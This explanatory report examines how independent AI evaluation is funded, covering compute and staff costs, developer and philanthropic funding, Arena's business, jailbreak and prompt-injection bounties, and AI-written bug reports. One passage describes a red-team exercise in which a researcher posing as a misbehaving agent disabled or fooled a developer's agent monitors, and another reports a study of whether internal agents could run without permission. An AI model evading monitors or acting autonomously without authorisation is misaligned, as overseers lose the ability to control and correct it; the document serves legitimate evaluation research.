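# Can market mechanisms sustainably pay for independent evaluation of AI systems?

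## What is independent AI evaluation, and who pays for it now?

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models and systems to learn what they can do, how they fail and what harm they could cause. It is independent when the tester did not build the system and does not depend on the approval of the company that did (the developer). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds two practical conditions, that the evaluator can run and repeat the tests and that it can keep doing so over time. An evaluator that is free to publish whatever it finds may still fail to meet both conditions, for instance if a company can cut off its computing credits.

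Independent evaluation is hard to fund because insurers, regulators, investors and ordinary users can all act on a published finding without having paid for it.

### What evaluators do

The most common kind of evaluation is the capability test, in which the evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, known as a benchmark, and scores the results. Terminal-Bench, for example, has 89 tasks for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer). Each agent attempts every task five times, and its score for a task is the share of attempts that succeed. Harder tests look more like jobs. In MirrorCode, which the research groups Epoch AI and METR built, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks.

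Evaluators also try to defeat safeguards. Often they look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse, but they also test companies' internal defences. In one exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the developer Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI agent to test the software that monitors Anthropic's real agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very difficult, because they do reason in readable text when a task is hard. It took an expert with inside access to see that the result was much less alarming than it first looked.

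An audit is broader still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditors who check a company's safety and security claims against its governance records, training processes, use of computing power and interviews with staff. It recommends that auditors cover the whole organisation because a model can do harm without going on sale, for example when the company uses it internally or a thief steals it. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

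Audit findings also go out of date, so evaluation is a running cost. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What the work costs

The best public cost figures are for computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large academic evaluation, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at about $40,000. That covered 21,730 task attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or just under $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later and larger set of results, gives a median cost of roughly $800 to test one agent on eight benchmarks.

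Evaluation costs vary widely. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829 on a leading model. Another project spent $22,000 comparing agent setups and found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, much of it due to the software around the model.

The price of any given level of AI performance falls quickly, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen. It attributes this to people wanting to test the newest models, which are larger and produce much longer chains of reasoning. Evaluators also cannot safely save money by cutting tests short, because doing so can make a system look weaker than it is. In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability and the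 difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that thorough and timely evaluation may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. It also argues against waiting for prices to drop, because by the time a capability is cheap to test, it is also cheap to use and many more people have it.

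None of these computing figures includes wages, which may well be the larger expense. Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it needs people who understand the newest safety research well enough to challenge a developer's arguments. Those people could work for the developers instead, so METR has to compete with them for staff.

### Why money alone is not enough

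Anyone can pay to use a released AI product and test it. But much of what matters for evaluation isn't publicly available, including models still in development, a model's internal workings, versions without safeguards, and records of past incidents. Developers decide who sees these and on what terms. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, and that when a developer does grant further access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

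METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best recent example of what access makes possible and how it reduces an evaluator's independence. The report examines whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they use and monitor AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small operation of this kind but could not make it hard to shut down. An outsider with access only to public products could not have reached that conclusion.

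The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, they could redact confidential material, and any of them could have dropped out silently before agreeing to what METR would disclose. METR takes no money from developers, but it writes that its need for good working relationships with them affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to take those conclusions seriously.

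Access also creates extra work, such as protecting confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strict end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

New funding will not remove this dependence. Unless it comes with access, it will mostly pay for more testing of what the public can already use.

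### Why too little testing gets bought

Suppose ten organisations, such as hospitals, banks and insurers, all rely on the same AI model. A test of that model costs $100,000, and the result is worth $20,000 to each of them. Together they would gain $200,000, so the test is worth doing. But an organisation that paid for it alone would lose $80,000, so none of them will do so.

They could split the cost at $10,000 each, which would leave all ten $10,000 ahead. But any one of them does better by staying out if the other nine still buy the test. Those nine pay about $11,100 each and still profit, while the one that stays out keeps its full $20,000 benefit. The same reasoning applies to a second company that drops out, and a third. With six payers, each pays about $16,700 and still comes out slightly ahead. With five, each only breaks even. So up to four companies can avoid paying while the rest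 still profit. Every company would prefer to be one of those four, and if too many hold out, the test won't be bought.

Economists call published evaluation findings a public good because people can benefit from them without paying, so buyers fund too little evaluation. One remedy is to keep the findings secret and sell them to subscribers. That can raise money, but it excludes people whom the evaluator could have informed at no extra cost, and a warning about a dangerous system is most useful when everyone hears it.

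Another solution is to find one party with enough at stake to pay the full cost. If the developer in this example would gain $150,000 from learning where its model fails, it will buy the test without waiting for anyone else. Developers are often in this position, which largely explains why so much evaluation money comes from them. Their interests also affect what they buy. A developer profits from finding a weakness it can fix, or from a flattering comparison with a rival, but it has much less reason to pay to publish a result that would put customers off.

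### Who pays in 2026

Philanthropy supports much of the evaluation that deals with severe risks. METR, a nonprofit, is funded mainly by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers, the companies at the leading edge of the field. METR's *Why donate?* attributes the trustworthiness of its evaluations to this broad base of independent donors. METR discloses, however, that it makes heavy use of free tokens, which let it run the companies' models without charge. Adan and colleagues would count that as a partial dependence, because in their scheme a provider can withdraw its tokens, whereas the evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for as long as it runs.

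Donors have also paid for the tests themselves. In its *Request for Proposals*, which stopped taking applications in April 2025, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered money for harder benchmarks of dangerous capabilities and for better ways of giving outsiders access. Benchmarks from an earlier round of its grants had already been used in official tests of new models before release. That is a success, but a grant programme can end when the donor's priorities change.

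Governments test models and pay others to do so. AISI runs its own evaluations and helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a technical contract with the European AI Office, the European Union's supervisor for general-purpose AI. Public money does not spread testing capacity very evenly. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

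Developers also pay for evaluation, in an increasingly busy commercial market. Its best-known firm is Arena, formerly LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, and Arena turns the votes into a free public ranking. In September 2025 the company began selling a private service to developers and other businesses. According to LMArena's *New Product*, customers get detailed evaluations based on the votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

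Arena's sales quickly grew to an annual rate of $100 million, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months*. That is 2,500 times the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 exercise. Investors put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). In *Design Arena*, the research firm Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a separate ranking site, was earning at a rate of $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from contracts with leading developers.

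So there is plenty of money for a certain kind of evaluation. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Angelopoulos said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training. It is fairly clear that developers are largely buying help in improving their models, and the public ranking comes with it. They pay by use rather than by subscription, so the $100 million pace of sales could slow.

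Arena earns this money from companies that it ranks. Its stated policy is to apply the same method to every model, whatever the commercial relationship, and some of its rules are strict. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. The rules for unreleased models are looser. A developer may enter several versions under false names, see the results privately, receive users' conversations to help it improve the models, and withdraw a version before the test is complete. This is sensible product testing, but it also gives developers ways to game the ranking, which becomes a serious problem once people bet on it.

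In the developer-pays model, the company being tested pays the evaluator directly. This model has a mixed record in other industries, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

### Four other ways to pay, and how to judge them

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a defined kind of flaw. A prize is a fixed sum, announced in advance, for the best entries in a contest. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on the answer to a stated question, so someone who has tested a system can profit from what they know. Token rewards are newly created units of a cryptocurrency that a network pays to participants who do the testing or score it. Existing holders fund these rewards, because creating new units makes their own worth less.

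All four can put money in front of testers. Whether they can keep good independent evaluation going depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the payer have a continuing reason to pay? Models change and findings expire, so a single burst of generosity or investor enthusiasm buys a snapshot. Arena's customers have a reason to come back with each new model. The ten organisations in the example have a reason to want the next test, and the same reason to leave the bill to someone else.

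2. Is the tester free of the tested company? Cash is the obvious tie, but access and free computing can bind as well, as METR's experience shows.

3. Does the reward follow the quality of the work? Paying for every report encourages people to send more reports, and paying for good news encourages leniency. A grant avoids both problems by paying the evaluator whatever it finds, which leaves the donor to judge whether the work was any good.

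4. Is there money to check the claims? Somebody has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, or that an evaluator who found nothing looked properly. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of the auditors themselves, and they propose an official "auditor of auditors" on the lines of the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Checking costs money even when the claim turns out to be worthless, so a scheme that pays testers only for genuine findings still has to pay someone to turn the others down.

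## How do bounties for AI flaws work, and do higher rewards buy better findings?

Technology companies commonly use bounties to find security flaws in their software, and AI developers first offered them for the same purpose. OpenAI's first bounty (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws.

Bounties for finding failures in a model's safeguards came later. When Anthropic announced a new programme in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers to find such failures, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic had already been paying a small invited group, according to its *Model safety bug bounty*.

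### From application to payment

OpenAI's biology bounty pays people to defeat the safeguards that stop its models from answering dangerous biological questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and need an existing ChatGPT account. OpenAI also invites testers it already trusts. Accepted participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and join a private platform.

The task is to find a universal jailbreak, a single reusable input that gets the model to answer every question on a fixed list. The tester must start from a fresh conversation and must not set off OpenAI's moderation. The April 2026 terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), set five questions and covered one model in one product, the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. The first person to succeed would receive $25,000. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial success, but it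 owed nothing to someone who came second, even with a completely different universal jailbreak.

Two earlier rounds, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* for the ChatGPT agent and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), were a little more generous to runners-up. In each, OpenAI set ten questions and also promised $10,000 to the first team that answered them all using several different inputs. The number of questions and the model have both changed since, so success in one round would not mean the same as success in another.

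In July 2026 OpenAI turned these occasional contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The new rate applied to GPT-5.6 and to the last weeks of testing on GPT-5.5. The ongoing programme is an improvement because testers can carry on as new models come out. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won.

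The testers can't say either, because the non-disclosure agreement in the April terms covers all prompts, responses, findings and communication with OpenAI. Someone who spent a month failing to break the model could not publish what they had tried.

### What developers pay for and what they exclude

Most people who find a flaw will never enter a private programme, but they can report some flaws through the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers AI agents. For example, OpenAI will pay for a prompt injection attack, which takes over someone else's agent by planting text where the agent will read it, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may make an exception for other out-of-scope flaws that lead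 directly to harm and have a definite fix.

The public safety programme has paid very little. A few days after the launch, Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported a maximum reward of $7,500 and two awards so far, averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, later reported six awards in total and an average of $250 over the previous three months. These figures do not include the biology bounty. The public programme's minimum award is also $250, so every award in those three months must have been the minimum. If the two early awards are among the six and the rest were at the minimum, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in all.

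OpenAI opened the programme to the public in March 2026. The essay says it started in July 2025, which makes six awards look like almost a year's results. The public programme was probably less than four months old when the essay was written, because the essay gives the biology reward as $25,000, the amount before the July increase.

The total may be low because OpenAI's products are fairly robust, which the essay considers most likely. It may also be low because few people know about the programme, or because OpenAI is interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects. Small payments are also normal for bounties. Quinn found that OpenAI's much older security bounty, with a maximum of $100,000, had made 417 awards but paid an average of only $590.95 over the latest three months.

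Security flaws now earn far higher rewards than safety flaws. OpenAI increased its security rewards in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for good reports and for loyal researchers can now raise it to $172,000, more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

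Anthropic divides its bounties in a similar way. Its private programmes pay for universal jailbreaks, and the maximum reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by 2026. In the May 2025 round, participants could test safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Outside evaluators rarely get such access, though it covered only the defence that Anthropic wanted tested. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its public security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people to report those by email and does not promise payment.

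Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, such as an attack that makes an agent take harmful actions or leak a user's private emails. It doesn't pay people for getting a model to produce forbidden content, and it sends reports about content to another channel. Google defines four categories of prompt-based attack but accepts only three in its bounty (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*).

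Some developers offered even less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in mid-2025 and found that Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws, while DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for universal jailbreaks or similar problems.

The same pattern holds across the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no way for outsiders to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that took a position on a given kind of flaw, 90% accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations. The paper also examined 320 recorded incidents involving AI companies. Most concerned unsafe content,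 which is among the flaws companies are least willing to accept reports about.

### Why developers set these terms

Developers have some good reasons for these limits. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI said in 2023 that it was excluding safety problems from its security bounty because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and took a great deal of specialist research to investigate. An engineer can often repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, but stopping a jailbreak may require retraining a model or adjusting a filter, and a slightly different wording may still work.

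This also helps explain why jailbreak bounties have narrow targets. With a fixed list of questions, the tester and the developer both know what counts as success. An open offer to pay for any harmful answer would lead to many arguments about what is harmful. Someone also has to check every claim, including the growing number written by AI.

The reasons for secrecy are strongest in biology, where anyone who wanted to misuse the model could use a published universal jailbreak to do it. In its security policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Researchers need Anthropic's written confirmation before they disclose a flaw. Vetting entrants keeps dangerous material among people with a legitimate reason to see it and limits the workload. Anthropic has said that a small invited group lets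 it give testers timely feedback.

The 50% rule in OpenAI's public programme is harder to defend. OpenAI wants to exclude flukes, since a model can respond differently to the same input. But an attacker who can try a thousand times doesn't need a method that works half the time. OpenAI's bounty rules partly address this by allowing less reliable attacks, but the researcher must show that the impact is still high.

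### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

The best evidence on the effect of higher rewards comes from ordinary security bounties. In July 2024 Google made the first substantial change to the rewards in its main bounty programme since 2013. It raised the maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the reports submitted before and after the change. Its authors all work at Google Research, which gave them access to internal records.

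Their data run from January 2023 to December 2024 and cover 957 distinct security bugs from 487 researchers, excluding bugs that came from special grants or live events. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes that had not changed their rewards. They stopped at the end of 2024 because other companies raised their rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became popular, and either change could have affected the results.

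After rewards increased, the average number of bugs rose 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. In the comparison programmes it rose 11%, which could easily be chance. The 37% rise is unlikely to be chance, but reports might have been climbing anyway. Wang and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, fitting one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the gap between the lines at the changeover. They estimated a jump of about 10 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the study doesn't establish that the higher rewards caused the increase in the total.

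Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may also have raised the total. When the researchers removed all cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in the most valuable bugs remained.

To measure how strongly researchers responded to money, the study uses the elasticity of supply. This is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward that Google actually paid. The average reward rose from $1,507 to $4,175, an increase of 177%, so:

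elasticity = 36.6% ÷ 177% ≈ 0.21

At that rate, doubling the reward brings in roughly 20% more bugs. An elasticity above 1 would mean the number of bugs rises faster than the reward. The results varied widely by type of bug.

| Kind of bug | Extra bugs per month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 (most sensitive systems) | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
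| High merit (exceptional reports) | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |

The Tier 0 result rests on very few bugs, which is why its confidence interval is so wide. Tier 0 bugs rose from about 1% of all bugs to about 7%, or from roughly one every three months before the reward increase to three a month afterwards. But the bottom of the interval is still well above 1, and the jump in July 2024 was statistically significant for this group. Wang and colleagues regard the jump as their closest thing to causal evidence, but warn that some outside event could have contributed.

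The results are less encouraging by severity, which depends on how damaging the attack is, than by tier, which depends on which system the bug affects. The average reward for high-severity bugs more than tripled, but Google received only 55% more of them. Higher rewards clearly seem to have bought more of the findings whose rewards Google raised most, but it's much less clear that they bought more serious findings in general.

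The extra bugs were also expensive. Google was paying about $53,000 a month in this programme before the change and about $202,000 afterwards. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each of the 13 extra bugs, nearly three times the average reward, because a company that raises its rewards also pays more for the bugs it would have received anyway. This comparison slightly understates what Google gained, since the mix of bugs was also more valuable, but a sponsor with a fixed budget would need to account for the added expense.

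### Who responded to the money

After rewards rose, the number of new researchers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Researchers who already knew the programme also shifted to more valuable targets, and the share of bugs in Tier 2, the second-lowest tier, fell by about half.

Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of bounty hunter. Professionals earn a large part of their income from bounties and go where the pay is highest. Others come across a bug while using a product and report it, and a larger reward makes little difference to them because they weren't searching for bugs.

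This helps explain an apparent conflict with earlier research. In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng used data from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, and found that researchers responded only weakly to higher pay. Google's overall elasticity is also low, so the two studies agree on the total. The difference arises because the Google study looks at rare, valuable bugs separately. A roughly tenfold rise in Tier 0 bugs added only three to a monthly total of 35, a change that would barely show up in an analysis that counts all bugs together.

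The type of data matters too. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier studies could only observe companies as they were, which made it hard to identify causes or to measure the response for each kind of bug. For instance, a company with well-defended software may have to offer high rewards and still receive few reports, which makes high rewards look ineffective. Google, by contrast, changed the rewards for the same software on a known date.

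The Google study couldn't establish where the productive newcomers came from. They had not moved from Google's other programmes, but some may have left other companies' bounties, since Google was the only large company known to have raised its rewards at the time. If so, part of Google's gain was a loss to those companies. Few people have the skills to test AI systems, so doubling the reward for breaking one developer's model might likewise mostly draw testers away from another's.

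### Would higher rewards work for jailbreaks?

No comparable study of AI safety bounties exists, and Google's elasticities can't simply be applied to OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 because the programs differ. Anyone could take part in Google's, and researchers could choose from a huge range of software. OpenAI decides who may enter and pays the full reward only for one specific result.

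Anthropic's experience suggests that money isn't the main attraction for many testers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early bounty in which 183 people tried to get past a prototype of a new filtering system. They had to obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. BGR reported that they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, that the reward was $15,000 and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Even if someone had won, the reward would have come to less than $5 per hour of the group's work. Curiosity, reputation and the chance to try an unreleased system must account for much of that effort.

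Professionals are more likely to calculate what a reward is worth to them. A tester who thinks they have a 5% chance of winning should value a $25,000 reward at $1,250 and a $50,000 reward at $2,500. An expected $2,500 might justify a few days of skilled work, but not a month. A larger reward could therefore attract the people most likely to succeed, as it seems to have done at Google, though a developer could also attract them by paying for more than one success.

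### How independent is a bounty hunter?

Unlike evaluators hired by the developer, bounty hunters earn money only by finding flaws, so they have no reason to be lenient. They also don't depend on one company for a salary, and they can stop whenever they like.

In other respects, the developer is in control. It chooses what to test and who may test it, then decides whether a finding counts and therefore whether it has to pay. Under Anthropic's security policy, for example, the company determines at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists.

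Developers do have some incentive to be fair, because researchers who feel cheated will go elsewhere. Anthropic has sometimes paid more than it promised. In a public challenge in February 2025, it advertised two rewards totaling $30,000 and paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Bounty rules can also protect testers from one of the risks of probing a system without permission. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules and test its systems in good faith, though Anthropic again decides what counts as good faith.

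The most serious limit of bounties is that the developer can control whether findings are published. Fixing a flaw benefits all of the developer's users, but a confidential report doesn't help a hospital choose between two AI models or inform a regulator. If the developer would rather not fix the flaw, a confidentiality agreement can amount to paying the researcher to keep quiet about it.

Secrecy can also stop a warning from reaching other developers. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many companies' models, and that whoever finds one usually has to report it to each company separately. Anthropic's security policy explicitly allows reporting a flaw to other companies. OpenAI's biology terms cover all findings and, on their face, could prevent it. Longpre and colleagues have built a system that can send one report to several developers and public databases, but it only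 helps testers who are free to share what they know. Of the 12 reporting channels they examined, nine allowed public disclosure and three allowed anonymous reports.

### What it means when nobody wins

A bounty is much better at showing that a system has a flaw than at showing that it is safe. When nobody claims the reward, the safeguards may be strong, but the right people may not have tried, or the reward may have been too small to keep them interested.

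When a bounty turns up no flaws, the result is stronger evidence of safety if testers put in more effort. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and that each tester has a 1% chance of finding it if it exists. If 20 people try and fail, the probability that it exists falls only to 45%. If 183 people fail, as in Anthropic's early bounty, it falls to 14%, which is fairly reassuring.

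But 1% may be too optimistic. The February 2025 challenge attracted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in a week. Three of the four winning teams needed several jailbreaks or found one that was only borderline universal, and the fourth found a true universal jailbreak. If each tester's chance is closer to 1 in 339, then 183 failures leave the probability at 37%. The challenge shows that a larger group can find in a week what thousands of hours of earlier testing had failed to find on a similar system. Anthropic was testing a different version of its defences by then, so the success doesn't prove that the earlier testers missed something.

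To use a negative result, outsiders need to know how many people tried, for how long, how skilled they were and what access they had. Anthropic published some of this information for its early bounty. Testers in OpenAI's biology programme have agreed to confidentiality, so only OpenAI can provide it.

Even complete figures would cover only the questions the developer chose to ask. A model that resists attempts to make it answer five biological questions may still give bad medical advice or help someone break into a computer network. It may also behave badly when nobody is attacking it, and current bounties pay little or nothing for finding that out. Measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use requires systematic testing that records successes as well as failures, and a tester who is paid only for failures has no reason to do that work.

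## Can bounties survive a flood of AI-written reports?

Someone has to read every report that a bounty attracts. Finding a flaw and writing it up used to take enough effort to keep the number of reports manageable, but AI tools have now removed much of that effort. During 2026 several well-known software bounties stopped paying, and others cut their rewards or restricted who could take part.

### What closed in 2026

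The bounty for curl, free software that transfers data over the internet, was one of the first to end, at the end of January 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had long supported bounties as a way to attract skilled researchers. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, Stenberg found that the share of reports revealing a real vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, while the number of reports doubled. In one 16-hour period at the start of 2026, curl received seven reports, none of which identified a vulnerability.

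The Internet Bug Bounty followed on 27 March, when HackerOne stopped taking new submissions because AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects (whose code anyone can read and reuse) could fix them. Software companies funded the shared programme, which had paid more than $1.5 million in rewards, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The person who found a flaw received 80% of the reward and the project that fixed it received 20%. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, which volunteers maintain and which has no bounty budget of its own (OpenJS Foundation, 2026).

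Companies had trouble too. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. The open-source programme is separate from Google's main bounty, whose top reward tripled in 2024. The open-source programme had paid $100 to $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

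Google blamed the freeze of its open-source bug bounty on a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already complained in March about AI-written reports of trivial or non-existent bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google has promised an update in early 2027 but has not promised to reopen the program.

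Google still expects to pay more in bounties in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid the previous year, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*. It has raised its top rewards for Android and cut its standard rewards for Chrome, where AI makes it easy to produce detailed reports of little value.

### Worthless reports and valid ones

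These closures had two causes. One was a surge of worthless reports. At Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for OpenAI and other companies, the queue of unchecked reports grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely because of low-quality submissions. Much smaller numbers can overwhelm volunteers. Node.js's security team could not handle the more than 30 invalid reports it received between mid-December and mid-January.

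The other problem was that valid reports arrived faster than anyone could fix the flaws. At curl, this problem replaced the first within months. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that reports fell sharply after the bounty ended. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may have confused some senders. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

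By April curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15% to 16% of them were real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The rate had been below 5% the year before, so curl was receiving at least six times as many valid reports, and it was paying for none of them. By late May it was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted.

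Better AI tools probably explain part of the drop in junk reports after the payments ended, because developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. But Google was still offering money in September and still receiving mostly invalid reports. Money may attract speculative reports even when the tools can produce better ones, but these projects differ too much to be sure.

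Even with better filtering, someone has to confirm the flaw in each valid report, work out which versions it affects, write a fix and warn users. curl's maintainers took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports, except those from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), there were no emergencies, and nobody bought a contract to have reports handled during the break.

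Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have been leaving it to someone else to pay, and two weeks' notice gave large companies very little time to sign a contract. Whatever the reason, no new money came in, even when a service that many companies depend on was temporarily lost.

Some projects are trying to reduce the work of handling valid reports. Since late October, curl has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public. The security lead of Node.js proposed a similar change in February, because many reports were nearly identical and anyone with a capable AI model could produce them. The OpenJS Foundation described such findings as "effectively public already". If attackers can find the same flaws as easily, keeping the reports secret does little to protect users.

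### The economics of a bad report

Suppose AI lets someone write a report for $1, and the report has a 2% chance of earning $500:

expected profit = 0.02 × $500 − $1 = $9

The report is worth sending even though it will almost certainly fail. A person who sends a thousand of them spends $1,000 and can expect to earn about $10,000. At these prices, a report is profitable to send if its chance of success is better than 1 in 500. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bounties at Microsoft, told Computer Weekly, "Any payment can be enough incentive for low-cost AI labour."

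The company pays for triage, the work of checking incoming reports to find the valid ones. If 5% of reports are valid and each takes $50 of staff time to check, the company has to check 20 reports to find a good one:

triage cost per valid report = $50 ÷ 0.05 = $1,000

Triage costs much less per valid report when more of the reports are valid. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its bounty since 2017, or about 19%. If each submission cost $50 to check, triage would cost about $264 per valid report. HackerOne told Computer Weekly that curl's experience was unusual because most of HackerOne's customers have help with triage. HackerOne sells that help, so it has an interest in the claim, but the Sophos figures suggest that a well-staffed programme can cope with many invalid reports.

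Better reports can still push a bounty program over budget. The example below roughly follows the change at curl, with twice as many reports and three times the share of valid ones. It assumes a $500 reward and a cost of $1,000 to fix each flaw.

| | Mostly worthless reports | More reports, and better ones |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 200 |
| Valid reports | 5 | 30 |
| Triage | $5,000 | $10,000 |
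| Fixes | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Rewards | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $12,500 | $55,000 |
| Cost per valid report | $2,500 | $1,833 |

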